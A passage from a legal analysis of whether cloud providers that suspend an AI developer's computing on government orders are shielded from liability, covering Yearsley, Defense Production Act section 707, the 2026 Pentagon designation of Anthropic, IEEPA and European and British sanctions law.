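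A more basic problem is that the provider, unlike the dike builder and the advertising agency, has no government contract to do this work. It could argue that it temporarily became the government's agent, since the *Yearsley* opinion mentions agents and officers as well as contractors. The developer would reply that a restaurant that closes on a health inspector's orders does not become the inspector's agent. The developer's argument seems stronger.

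Even if a court accepted the provider's argument, *Yearsley* would add little against a claim for breach of contract. The defence probably works only when the order is valid, and impracticability will usually excuse the provider then anyway. It would be more useful against a tort claim. For example, if a valid order required the provider to withhold a saved model, the provider could use *Yearsley* against a claim for conversion, where the contract defences may not help.

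### Letters of assurance from the Attorney General

The provider's lawyer might ask the official for a letter promising that the company will not face legal consequences. In 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi sent such letters to companies that served TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Those companies had kept a customer that a statute required them to drop, which is the reverse of a halt, but the letters show how much protection an executive assurance gives.

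The statute barred app stores and cloud companies from supporting TikTok from 19 January 2025, with penalties of $5,000 per user. TikTok had 170 million American users, so a cloud company could in theory have owed $850 billion. *Trump's TikTok Executive Order and the Limits of Executive Non-Enforcement* (Rozenshtein, 2025) describes how Oracle and Akamai cut TikTok off when the law took effect and restored service after Donald Trump, then president-elect, promised to protect them. On his first day in office, Trump suspended enforcement for 75 days and later extended the suspension to 19 June.

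Lawfare lists ten companies that received letters, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In the Department of Justice's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025), Bondi told companies that they had committed no violation and incurred no liability. In some letters she also said the department was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims the United States might have had" against the recipient.

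The protection varied between companies. Amazon received a waiver in March for the period up to 5 April. When Bondi wrote again in April to cover the extension, she repeated the waiver for Apple and Google but not for Amazon or Oracle. Microsoft's letter of 5 April had no waiver either, and the waiver it received three days later covered only the period that had already ended. The March letter to Digital Realty, which owns data centres, waived the government's claims against Amazon, apparently because someone had copied the paragraph from Amazon's letter. A lawyer who receives a letter like this should check which company the waiver names.

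A promise not to enforce a law rarely binds the government. Rozenshtein, writing before Bondi sent the waivers, explains that courts have sometimes protected people whom officials told that their conduct was legal, but have generally refused to protect people who relied on a promise not to prosecute. Otherwise, a president could suspend a statute by making promises. The reliance must also have been reasonable, which is harder to show for a large company with its own lawyers. A later administration would have had five years to sue, and Bondi's waivers were an attempt to remove that risk. After their release, Rozenshtein (2025) argued in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* that the Justice Department was advancing a radical theory of presidential power.

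Even an effective waiver would not stop the developer from suing. Bondi based hers on her authority over litigation in which the United States is a party, but a claim for breach of contract would belong to the developer. She also said that the department would file briefs or intervene in lawsuits to protect her exclusive authority to enforce the TikTok law. A provider could not assume that government lawyers would also defend it in a dispute over cloud fees.

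Presidents have sometimes disposed of private claims. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the suspension of American companies' claims against Iran as part of the settlement that ended the hostage crisis. The Court relied on Congress's long acceptance of such settlements with foreign countries, and the companies could take their claims to an international tribunal. A halt aimed at an American developer would normally have neither a history of congressional acceptance nor an alternative tribunal for the developer's claims.

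A provider still has reason to ask for a letter in which an official states that the agency has authority, names the statute and identifies the machines to be shut down. The provider can use the letter as evidence that it honestly believed the order was valid. That could help it prove impracticability, although the letter would not bar the developer's claim.

### The Pentagon's order to stop dealing with Anthropic

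On 27 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told military suppliers to cut off the AI developer Anthropic, though he had no statutory authority to do so. Anthropic had refused to let his department, formerly the Department of Defense, use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that the military's contractors, suppliers and partners could no longer "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately.

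Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell services to the military and rent computers to Anthropic. Hegseth's post, taken literally, required them to stop renting to Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) pointed out in its March opinion that, under the post, a company using Claude for its customer service chatbot could no longer be a defence contractor.

The formal designations were much narrower. The department issued them on 3 March under two procurement laws, sections 3252 and 4713, according to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*. Section 3252 lets the department exclude a supplier from contracts for certain national security systems, but it does not let the department forbid a cloud company from renting computers to the supplier for commercial work. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War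 Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the department.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the post and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records the government's concession that Hegseth's ban on commercial activity had no statutory basis. But she held that the ban was still a final decision with legal consequences. Any company that dealt with both Anthropic and the department before the March injunction would have violated the ban, and the department could have quietly punished the company by denying it new contracts. She concluded that Anthropic was entitled to have the ban set aside and to a permanent injunction.

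The government did better in the case over section 4713, where a divided federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation on 25 September, including limits on contractors' use of Claude for Pentagon work (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The decision did not revive the ban on all commercial activity. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

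Some companies cut or reconsidered their ties to Anthropic anyway. Judge Lin found that defence contractors had begun reviewing their reliance on Claude and that many were looking to end it. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner replaced Claude with a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Google, however, signed a hosting deal with Anthropic in March, so it evidently did not expect the ban to last.

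### What an obedient provider could have pleaded

Suppose a provider had suspended Anthropic's account on the evening of 27 February, and Anthropic had sued for breach of contract. A clause like Google's, which allows suspension at a government's request, would have given the provider its best defence. The provider would still have had to argue that a social media post addressed to every military supplier was a request to this one. AWS's suspension clause fits less well, because it concerns the risk of liability and Hegseth was threatening companies with the loss of business. A clause like CoreWeave's would probably have failed, since a ban with no statutory basis is hard to describe as a "legally binding demand". CoreWeave's force majeure clause covers "government actions" more generally, but the provider would have had to show that it could not reasonably keep the service running.

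Impracticability would have been harder to decide. Section 2-615 can protect a company that obeys an invalid order in good faith, and Judge Lin's finding that the ban demanded immediate compliance would have helped the provider. Law firms were also warning clients that the ban might apply broadly and that military contractors might be wise to reconsider their relationships with Anthropic.

Anthropic would have replied that the government had no power to compel the provider, whereas it could compel the supplier in *Harriscom*. The department could only stop buying from the provider, and a company that drops one customer to avoid the painful loss of a large one has usually made a business decision. The provider's best answer would have been Hand's point about serious reprisals, because the department could have excluded it from billions of dollars of work. A court might have accepted that for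 a few days while the provider sought advice, but it would have been hard to sustain for a month.

The provider's position would also have weakened as the facts became clearer. The letter Anthropic received on 4 March concerned only the department's own systems. A government lawyer later told Judge Lin that Hegseth's post had no legal effect, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. The provider could have pointed out that the government's lawyers still refused to agree to an injunction against the ban and said the department would take action as needed. It lost that excuse when the judge granted the injunction on 26 March, and a provider that kept the account suspended after that would have had no good defence outside its contract.

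*Yearsley* would not have protected a provider at any stage because Hegseth had no valid authority to give. Anthropic could sue the officials because the ban was illegal. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court allowed a similar claim against a New York regulator accused of pressing insurers to drop the association because of its views. But a developer's claim against the officials does not give the provider a defence, and an injunction against the government does not compensate for lost computing time.

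A provider in this position should have asked the department in writing whether the ban covered commercial cloud services, and kept Anthropic's machines running while it waited for an answer. If it felt it had to suspend something, it could have started with the Claude services it supplied to the military.

### A voluntary accord

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it is not a halt order. A company can decline to join such an accord and normally faces no direct legal penalty for breaking a commitment, although a regulator might accuse it of misleading the public. Even a promise to suspend dangerous customers would therefore be the provider's own choice, and a promise to the government does not reduce what a provider owes a developer.

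*Harriscom* may offer a way around this, because the court excused a supplier that had formally agreed to withdraw "voluntarily". But officials had the power to stop the shipments and had already detained one. A provider that suspended a developer to honour a voluntary commitment would need similar evidence that the government could, and would, have forced it to act. If the developer had joined the same accord, the provider could argue that the developer should have expected the suspension, but the developer would still have made its promise to the White House rather than to the provider.

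An official might also ask a provider to suspend a developer in the spirit of the accord. The provider could rely on that request only if its contract allows suspension at a government's request, as Google's standard terms do. A provider that wants to act on its voluntary commitments should reserve the right to do so in its customer contracts, though a large developer will probably ask for a lower price in return.

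## Section 707 of the Defense Production Act

Section 707 of the Defense Production Act addresses nearly the same problem that a cloud provider would face, in which a company fails a customer because it is following a government order. Congress passed the Act in September 1950 so that the Truman administration could organise industry for the Korean War. The Act still lets the President require factories to do military work first, and section 707 shields them from liability to customers whose orders are delayed as a result.

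The section protects a company even if a court later strikes the order down, whereas the *Yearsley* defence probably does not. But Section 707 applies only to orders issued under the Act, which Congress wrote to get things produced. A provider that relies on it after cutting off a developer therefore has to show that the Act also covers orders to stop work.

### What the words cover

Under the first sentence of Section 707 (50 U.S.C. 4557), no person is liable for damages or penalties for any act or failure to act that results "directly or indirectly" from compliance with a rule, regulation or order "issued pursuant to" the Act. This protection applies even if a court or other competent authority later declares the order invalid.

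The phrase "no person" in Section 707 is broad because the Act defines a person to include companies, other organised groups, and state and local governments. The section can therefore protect the landlord who cuts the power and the network company that blocks the traffic, as well as the provider. Until 1952 the section referred to a person's compliance as "his" compliance, but Congress then struck out "his", according to the notes in the U.S. Code. The change most naturally means that one company can rely on another's compliance. If the landlord obeys an order to cut the power to the provider's machines, the provider's failure to serve the developer results from the landlord's compliance. The developer could make the same argument if its own customers sue over the lost service.

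The phrase "damages or penalties" is narrower. It covers the developer's claims for replacement machines and lost profits, but not a demand that the provider turn the cluster back on, and probably not a claim for the return of prepaid fees. The section also does not stop the developer from ending the contract if the contract allows it, or compensate the provider for idle machines. In the earlier example of 100,000 accelerators switched off for 30 days, section 707 could defeat both the $72 million claim for replacement costs and the $2 billion claim for lost profits, but the provider would still be $180 million short.

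The words "held liable" suggest a defence to liability, not a right to avoid the lawsuit. After *GEO*, if a trial judge wrongly refused to apply section 707, the provider would therefore probably have to finish the trial before it could appeal.

The phrase "any act or failure to act" covers both revoking the developer's credentials and failing to supply the promised capacity. Nothing in the phrase limits it to breach of contract, so a provider could also invoke Section 707 against a conversion claim if the order required it to withhold a saved model. It is less clear whether courts would accept this defense, because the government has argued for a narrower reading.

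The words "directly or indirectly" help a provider whose shutdown causes side effects. If the order allows three hours and saving the model takes five, the lost work results from compliance. If an engineer wipes the wrong disk, the developer can fairly argue that carelessness caused the loss. It is harder to judge a provider that switches off 100,000 accelerators under an order covering 60,000. The provider would argue that it could meet the deadline only by closing the whole hall. If that is true, the loss of the other 40,000 may be an indirect result of compliance. If closing the hall was merely easier, a court should reject the argument, because the provider could have complied and left the other 40,000 running.

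The protection for complying with invalid orders also has a time limit. It applies to an order "thereafter" declared invalid, so it covers what the provider did before the ruling. A provider that keeps the cluster off after a judge has set the order aside is no longer complying with an order, so the protection does not cover the continued shutdown.

### Wartime origins

A 1941 law on defence priorities used similar words to protect companies from damages for a default under a contract that resulted directly or indirectly from obeying a priority order. Section 707 replaced "default under any contract" with "any act or failure to act". This change is the best textual evidence that Congress meant to go beyond contract claims.

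Section 707's protection for companies that follow an order later held invalid resembles a provision of the Emergency Price Control Act of 1942, which set wartime limits on prices and rents. That law protected people who had followed a price regulation in good faith, even if a court later held the regulation invalid. Section 707 doesn't require good faith, so a provider's lawyer who privately doubts the order can still advise compliance. Under section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, those doubts might become evidence against the company.

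The second sentence of section 707 forbids suppliers from charging higher prices or imposing worse terms for priority orders under the Act. It has little to do with a halt, but it shows that Congress had in mind a supplier with two customers and a government that wanted one of them served first.

The Commerce Department's regulations for the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the programme that puts Title I into practice, repeat the protection in a section called "Protection against claims". It protects people who comply with the rules or with an "official action", a term that covers formal directives. The rules draw their authority from other statutes as well as the Act, including a Selective Service provision on military supplies, so a provider that obeyed an action under one of those other statutes could cite the regulation. But it is doubtful that a regulation can defeat a state-law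 contract claim unless an Act of Congress supports it.

### Late aircraft and informal priorities

The leading case is *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation*, a federal appeals court decision written by Ainsworth (1976). It arose because the military wanted aircraft parts during the Vietnam War. Eastern had agreed to buy nearly 100 jets from Douglas Aircraft for about half a billion dollars, and sued because 90 of them arrived a total of 7,426 days late. By then Douglas had run out of cash and merged with McDonnell.

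McDonnell Douglas blamed most of the delay on the government. Officials had asked the aviation industry to put certain military projects ahead of civilian work. Sometimes they issued written ratings under the Defense Production Act, but they often got the same result by "jawboning", or informal persuasion. Subcontractors cooperated, and parts for Eastern's planes came late.

The trial judge ruled that only written government orders, issued in strict compliance with procurement regulations, could excuse a delay. He did not let the jury consider evidence of the informal requests. The jury excused none of the 7,426 days of delay, and the judgment against McDonnell Douglas was $24,552,659, one of the largest verdicts the appeals court had ever reviewed.

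The appeals court reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial. It held that informal military priorities could excuse a delay, relying on the contracts' clause about government acts and on the policy behind section 707. Officials could have issued formal ratings to any supplier that refused to cooperate, and protecting only suppliers who insisted on paperwork would have discouraged the cooperation the government needed. The court left open whether the delays were excusable, and a second jury would have had to decide how many of the lost days the military had caused.

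*Eastern* gives a provider some support for acting on the 11 p.m. call, before the letter arrives. But the case is weaker authority for section 707 alone, because the contracts had a broad clause on government acts. The officials also wanted particular goods for particular military projects, which the Act plainly allowed them to demand. An official who asks a provider to stop a training run would first have to identify the legal authority to demand that.

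### The meatpacking cases

During the Covid-19 pandemic, workers at plants run by the meat company Tyson Foods caught the virus, and some died. Employees and families sued in state courts, alleging that Tyson had failed to protect them. In 2020 Tyson moved the cases to federal court under a law for defendants who act under a federal officer. The government had encouraged Tyson to keep the plants open, but Tyson argued that this was a direction, and it invoked the Defense Production Act as one of its defences.

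Federal guidance seemed to help Tyson's case, because it classed food production as critical infrastructure and urged food workers to keep to their normal schedules. So did an executive order that President Trump signed on 28 April 2020, which cited the Act and declared meat and poultry essential to the national defence. But the order did not itself command Tyson to do anything. It passed the President's Title I powers over food to the Secretary of Agriculture, who never issued a binding order under them.

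In *Buljic v. Tyson Foods* (2021), about a pork plant in Waterloo, Iowa, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit sent the claims back to state court. It held that belonging to a critical industry and following general guidance did not mean Tyson was acting under a federal officer in March and April 2020. The Fifth Circuit, which had decided *Eastern*, reached the same result for Texas plants in *Glenn v. Tyson Foods* (2022). It found that Tyson had at most been strongly encouraged to stay open, and that nobody had ordered it to.

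Both rulings concerned which court should hear the claims, so neither decided how far section 707 reaches. They still weaken the case of a provider that relies on a speech, a general executive order or a call from a worried official. In *Glenn*, encouragement did not become a directive just because a presidential document cited the Act.

The Fifth Circuit's two decisions are compatible. In *Eastern*, officials wanted specific military work done first and had the power to require it. In *Glenn*, they wanted a whole industry to keep operating and left the decisions to the companies. If an official calls a provider and names the developer, the cluster and the deadline, the facts are closer to *Eastern*, but the provider should still ask for the directive in writing before relying on section 707.

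### Agent Orange and the limits of an immunity

*Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996) shows how the section applies to a company that settles claims against it. The government had used the Defense Production Act to require Hercules and another chemical company, Wm. T. Thompson, to make Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam. Veterans who blamed the chemical for their illnesses sued the manufacturers, which settled in 1984. Hercules paid about $18.8 million and Thompson about $3.1 million, and both then asked the government to reimburse them.

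Thompson cited section 707 as evidence that the government had implicitly promised to cover its losses. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the section provides "immunity, not indemnity". A provider that chose to settle with a developer would therefore have to pay the settlement itself.

The government also argued that section 707 protects a company only from customers whose orders it delayed or displaced to make way for priority work. The Court did not need to decide whether that was right. The argument fits the section's second sentence and its place in a law about priorities, but it is hard to reconcile with the words "any act or failure to act". A developer that loses its cluster is at least a customer whose order went unfilled, so section 707 would probably bar its contract claim even on the narrow reading. That reading might not bar a claim that the provider damaged the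 developer's files, and it almost certainly would not bar claims by anyone outside the contract.

### The argument that a halt is an allocation

Section 707 helps the provider only if the Act authorises the order. Title I gives the President two main powers. He can require companies to accept and perform contracts for the national defence ahead of other work. He can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" in the manner, on the conditions and to the extent he considers necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence.

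The second power easily covers computing capacity. The Act defines facilities to include buildings and services relating to their use, a definition that fits a data centre well, and the accelerators are materials. "National defense" includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so a President who feared that a model might attack the power grid could connect the halt to the Act's purpose.

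An allocation can also be an order to stop. The Commerce Department's rules allow directives that require a company to stop or reduce production, or prohibit the use of selected services or facilities. The government has issued such orders before. In October 1950 it banned the start of construction on places of amusement, to save building materials for defence. In 1942 the War Production Board closed most American gold mines under an earlier statute with nearly the same wording as Title I. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used Title I to stop exporters from shipping scarce respirators and surgical gloves abroad without its approval.

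A provider's lawyer could therefore describe the midnight letter as a directive prohibiting one use of a facility. On this view, the President does not have to say who should use the chips next, because the power to set conditions on use includes the power to forbid a dangerous use.

### The argument that it is not

To allocate ordinarily means to distribute something among competing uses. Each of the historical orders held back a scarce resource so that someone else could have it. Steel not used for bowling alleys could go into defence plants. The Board wanted the gold miners to dig for copper and other metals instead, and the masks that stayed in the country were for American hospitals. A halt order aimed at an unsafe training run leaves the chips idle. No defence project needs them, and the government would be just as worried if chips were plentiful.

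The Commerce Department's rules support this reading. They allow allocations only if priority orders cannot secure enough supply for defence needs or would severely disrupt the normal economy. The department must also spread the burden fairly among suppliers and not make any one company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. An order that singles out one provider because of what one of its customers is doing meets none of these conditions.

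The Act's history supports the same reading. The original Act had a separate title on requisitioning equipment and compensating its owner, which Congress let expire in 1953. If the allocation power already allowed the government to deprive someone of machines for any defence-related reason, Congress would have had much less need for the requisition title.

Courts have also become more sceptical of new uses of old statutes. In *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political significance. That rule would probably apply to a power to stop the training of any AI model in the country. An order covering one cluster for a few days is less sweeping, and the President could also point out that courts usually defer to him on national defence.

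The second argument is better. Title I can support an order that takes chips from a developer because the Pentagon needs them, and perhaps one that rations scarce computing among civilian users. It probably cannot support an order to leave the chips idle because the developer's model is dangerous. An agency could claim a shortage to justify such an order, but the developer would look for a memo giving the real reason. Officials' public statements about the developer could also become evidence, as they quickly did in Anthropic's lawsuits.

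### Buying the capacity

The government has a safer way to use Title I if it is willing to pay. Suppose the Pentagon needs computing for a classified simulation and places a priority-rated order for 60,000 of the provider's accelerators for 30 days. The provider must accept the order if it can fill it, and it has to displace the developer to fill it. Congress wrote section 707 for this situation. *Defense Production Act Lapse*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, explains that the section lets a company put rated work first without exposing itself to breach-of-contract claims from commercial customers.

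At $2.50 an hour each, the capacity would cost the Pentagon $108 million. The second sentence of section 707 would stop the provider from charging more than it does for comparable commercial work. The provider would still receive its normal price, so its revenue would hardly change. The developer would bear its own loss.

Although the purchase would be a lawful way to get computing, it would be a clumsy way to stop a model because the developer could rent other machines the next day unless the government bought those too. The regulations forbid an agency to use rated orders for more than it needs, and the Pentagon would have trouble justifying an order for 60,000 accelerators if it left them idle for a month. The invalidity clause would probably still protect the provider, which cannot easily tell what its customer does with the machines. But officials would risk having a court cancel the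 purchase if they planned it as a disguised halt.

Without section 707, a provider might find it cheaper to disobey the order than to break its contract with the developer. Title I makes wilful disobedience a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of $10,000, although general sentencing law can raise the fine. Executives would worry about prison, but the company could weigh a small fine against a contract worth billions.

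### If the order falls outside the Act

If an agency cites Title I and a court later holds that a halt is not an allocation, the developer would argue that the order was never "issued pursuant to" the Act, so section 707 does not apply. The provider would point to the clause about invalid orders. Whether section 707 applies probably depends on what is wrong with the order.

| What the provider obeyed | Likely result under section 707 |
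|---|---|
| A Commerce Department directive that cites Title I but rests on a mistake about supply | Protected |
| The same directive, which a court strikes down because Title I does not allow halts | Probably protected |
| An order that cites Title I, from a department that holds no power over computing under it | Uncertain |
| A telephone request from an official who could have issued a directive | Arguable after *Eastern*, but weak after the Tyson cases |
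| An order that cites another statute, or none | Not protected |

The developer's argument in the second row is too broad. An agency that exceeds its power under a statute has, in one sense, always acted outside the statute. If that were enough to remove the protection, the clause about invalid orders would cover almost nothing, and companies would again have to litigate each order before obeying it. It is more sensible to read an order as issued pursuant to the Act if an official who holds power under the Act claims to be using it.

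Section 707 must have some limit, however, or any official could cancel a private contract by citing the Act in a letter. Executive orders give the Commerce Department the power to allocate most industrial goods and services, which would include cloud computing, but they require the Defense, Energy or Homeland Security department to determine first that the programme promotes the national defence. An allocation order should also carry start and end dates and an authorised signature. A letter from another department without the determination, dates or signature looks much less like an order under the Act, and a court could reasonably expect a company with in-house lawyers to notice.

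The *AI Kill Switch Act* would give the shutdown power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, but under the present delegations that Secretary could not normally issue a directive for cloud computing, only support one from Commerce. The President can change the delegations by executive order, as he did for medical supplies in 2020, but he would have to do so before the letter went out.

The simplest case is the last row of the table, Hegseth's instruction to military suppliers to stop dealing with Anthropic. He did not rely on the Defense Production Act, so section 707 could not have protected a provider that obeyed him. If the midnight letter cites some other statute, the Act does not protect the provider just because the subject is national security. The provider also should not count on government lawyers finding a basis in Title I after it has shut off the machines.

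### A permanent shield for a temporary power

Section 707 has no expiry date because it is one of four provisions exempt from the Act's sunset clause, but Title I can lapse. The Act has contained a sunset clause since 1950, and Congress has renewed parts of it at least 53 times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). If Title I lapses, Section 707 remains in force, but the government loses the power to issue the orders that Section 707 covers.

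The most recent lapse began on 30 September 2025. Haynes Boone advised that contractors could keep performing existing rated orders and relying on section 707, but that agencies could not issue new rated contracts until Congress renewed the law. Congress renewed it that November. The Congressional Research Service counts one other lapse in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War.

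Since then Congress has renewed Title I a few months at a time. The annual defence bill moved the deadline from 30 January 2026 to 30 September 2026. A temporary spending law then moved it to 11 December (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The text the House passed on 1 September contains the same extension, according to U.S. Congress records. The President signed the law the next day (Smith, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, 2026).

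Title I was therefore still in force in early December 2026, but was due to expire within days. Cohen (2026), in *BGOV Budget*, reported that negotiators had not reached a spending deal after the weekend of 5 and 6 December, although lawmakers expected to see the text of both a funding bill and a defence bill on Monday 7 December. Either bill could extend Title I again.

The order's date could decide whether a provider is protected. If the midnight letter arrives on 12 December and Congress has not renewed Title I, the letter would rely on a power that no longer exists. The provider could still argue that the order was merely invalid. But the developer would have a strong reply, since an official cannot issue an order pursuant to an expired title, and a careful lawyer would have checked the date in the statute.

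A directive issued before the deadline to switch off a customer may not survive a lapse in the Act. The Act preserves contracts and other obligations "entered into" before a lapse, which covers a rated order that the provider has accepted, but a provider receives a shutdown directive without entering into it. If Title I expires in the third week of a 30-day halt, the provider should ask the agency in writing whether the directive still binds it. Section 707 should protect the provider until then, but if the directive has lapsed, keeping the machines off after that may no longer be compliance.

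### What H.R. 7688 would change

The most developed proposal for a longer renewal is H.R. 7688, which would extend the Act's expiring powers to 30 September 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41–0 on 15 April 2026, but nobody had introduced a matching Senate bill by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). An amendment prepared in June for the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) contains some of the same Title I language, so those changes could become law through that bill.

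The President can currently use Title I for what he considers "necessary or appropriate" to promote the national defence. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would delete "or appropriate". A halt would then have to be necessary, which would give a developer a better argument if the agency could have asked for a safety test or a short delay instead. But the President would still decide what is necessary, so the change may matter more to cautious government lawyers than to judges.

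The bill also adds an emergency condition. According to the Congressional Research Service, the President could invoke Title I only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The bill's wording is narrower. It puts the condition in subsection 101(b), which restricts when the President can use Title I to control the "general distribution" of a material in the civilian market. An order about one developer's cluster is hard to describe as controlling general distribution, so the condition might not apply to it.

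If the government tried to pause large training runs across the industry by controlling who may use accelerators, it would probably be controlling the general distribution of a material. For that, present law already requires the President to find that the material is scarce and essential to the national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market. H.R. 7688 would add the emergency condition and a one-year limit, which the President could extend by up to 180 days after reporting to Congress. A President can declare a national emergency by signing a proclamation, so the time limit would be the more serious obstacle.

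The bill would also raise the fine for disobeying a Title I order from $10,000 to $100,000. That is still less than the $125,000 it would cost to rent the 50,000 chips in the midnight example for one hour, at $2.50 per chip.

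## Sanctions law, export controls and the June 2026 order to Anthropic

Unlike the Defense Production Act, sanctions law exists to stop dealings. The main statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), lets the President block property and forbid transactions after he declares a national emergency over a foreign threat. It also gives companies that comply one of the broadest liability shields in American law. But IEEPA covers only dealings with a foreign element, and when the government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it relied on export control law, which has no comparable shield.

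### The two protections in IEEPA

Both protections are in section 1702(a)(3) of title 50, part of the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities*.

IEEPA's discharge clause makes compliance with a regulation, instruction or direction under the Act a "full acquittance and discharge for all purposes" of the company's obligation. If a sanctions order forbids a provider from serving a developer for 30 days, the provider no longer owes the developer those 30 days of computing. An older wartime law, reproduced on OpenJurist, protected only payments and transfers of property. For example, a bank that handed over a customer's deposit on the government's instructions did not also have to pay the customer. IEEPA protects "compliance" instead, which also covers refusing a service.

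Under the good-faith clause, no person can be "held liable in any court" for anything done or omitted in good faith in connection with administering the Act, or in reliance on it or on a direction issued under it. Unlike section 707, this clause is not limited to damages and penalties, but it has no express rule for invalid orders. A provider that relied on a sanctions order in good faith should keep this protection even if a court later strikes the order down. The discharge clause is less reliable in that case, because the developer could argue that no valid direction existed.

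In the Ninth Circuit case *Nia v. Bank of America, N.A.* (2026), Bank of America had done more than the sanctions rules required. It made certain customers, including Iranian citizens, prove periodically that they lived outside sanctioned territory. The bank treated one of Nia's immigration forms as temporary proof, asked repeatedly for newer documents and closed his account in October 2019, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026). According to the opinion on FindLaw, the bank had confused temporary and permanent proof of residence. Nia sued for discrimination and under California consumer law.

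Nia argued that the shield covered only what the sanctions rules required. Global Sanctions' *US appeals court judgment on IEEPA liability shield* (2026) explains that the rules on Iran target people who ordinarily live there and do not require banks to close accounts because of citizenship. The appeals court ruled for the bank on 13 April 2026. According to Legal Newsline, Judge VanDyke wrote that Nia's argument "has no root in the text of the statute", which leaves banks some discretion over how to comply. The court also found no real evidence that the bank had acted in bad faith.

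*Nia* would help a provider that cuts off more than the order requires. Suppose a sanctions order covers 60,000 accelerators and the provider, unsure which ones the sanctioned customer is using, switches off 100,000. The good-faith clause could protect it from liability for the other 40,000, but the contract defences probably would not. Nia did not sue for breach of contract, but the clause is not limited to particular kinds of claim. A provider that used sanctions as an excuse to drop an unprofitable customer would fail the good-faith test.

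### The foreign-interest requirement

The IEEPA power most relevant to a provider covers dealings in property "in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". The threat behind the emergency must also come wholly or substantially from outside the United States. Neither condition is normally met when an American developer with American owners trains a model in Virginia. If the midnight letter cited IEEPA in such a case, the provider could still plead good faith, but its lawyer would have to explain what foreign interest she thought the developer had.

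However, few large developers are purely domestic, and courts have read "any interest" broadly. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court held that the Treasury could block assets owned by an American corporation, an Illinois charity, because foreigners could have a beneficial interest in them. The government might make a similar argument about a developer with foreign investors. But most big American companies have foreign shareholders, so a court would probably hesitate to accept an argument that turns an emergency law about foreign threats into a general power over American business.

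The government can cut off a foreign developer much more easily. In January 2021 President Trump used IEEPA to order rules on American cloud providers' foreign customers, including rules that would let the government restrict or forbid their accounts. The Commerce Department proposed rules three years later. If they were finalized, a provider that closed an account under them could rely on both IEEPA protections.

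### The European and British shields

EU Regulation 269/2014 freezes the assets of people and companies linked to Russia's actions against Ukraine. Article 10 protects anyone who in good faith freezes assets or withholds funds or "economic resources" from liability, including a company's directors and employees, unless the customer proves negligence. A European bank that misread a residence document, as Bank of America did, could therefore be liable even if it acted in good faith. Article 11 goes further than IEEPA by forbidding anyone to satisfy contract claims by listed persons, or by people acting for them, where the sanctions affected performance.

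Article 10 would apply to a cloud provider only if the developer were on the sanctions list or connected to someone who was. Rented computing may count as an economic resource, since the developer can use it to make things to sell.

Section 44 of the UK's Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018 is shorter and covers more kinds of sanctions. A person who acts, or fails to act, "in the reasonable belief" that this complies with sanctions regulations is not liable to civil proceedings over it, even if the belief is wrong. British sanctions can also apply to British citizens. The government sanctioned one, the video blogger Graham Phillips, and the High Court upheld that decision in 2024.

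English judges examined section 44 in *Celestial Aviation Services v. UniCredit Bank*. Irish companies had leased aircraft to Russian airlines, and UniCredit's London branch had guaranteed payment under letters of credit from the Russian bank Sberbank. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the lessors demanded the money. UniCredit refused because it believed British sanctions forbade payment without a licence.

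The High Court ruled for the lessors in 2023. The Court of Appeal largely reversed that ruling in June 2024, holding that the sanctions did forbid payment until UniCredit had a licence. Lady Justice Falk also discussed section 44. In her view, it protects a company against the consequences of withholding payment, such as damages and costs, but does not cancel the debt itself. Later courts do not have to follow this reading, because the Court of Appeal no longer needed section 44 to decide the case.

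The distinction would matter to a developer that had paid in advance. If British sanctions stopped a provider from supplying $180 million of computing, section 44 could defeat a claim for damages over the interruption, but on the Court of Appeal's reading it probably would not let the provider withhold a refund the contract required. IEEPA's discharge clause is stronger because it ends the obligation itself, though only to the extent that the company complied.

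### No shield in export control law

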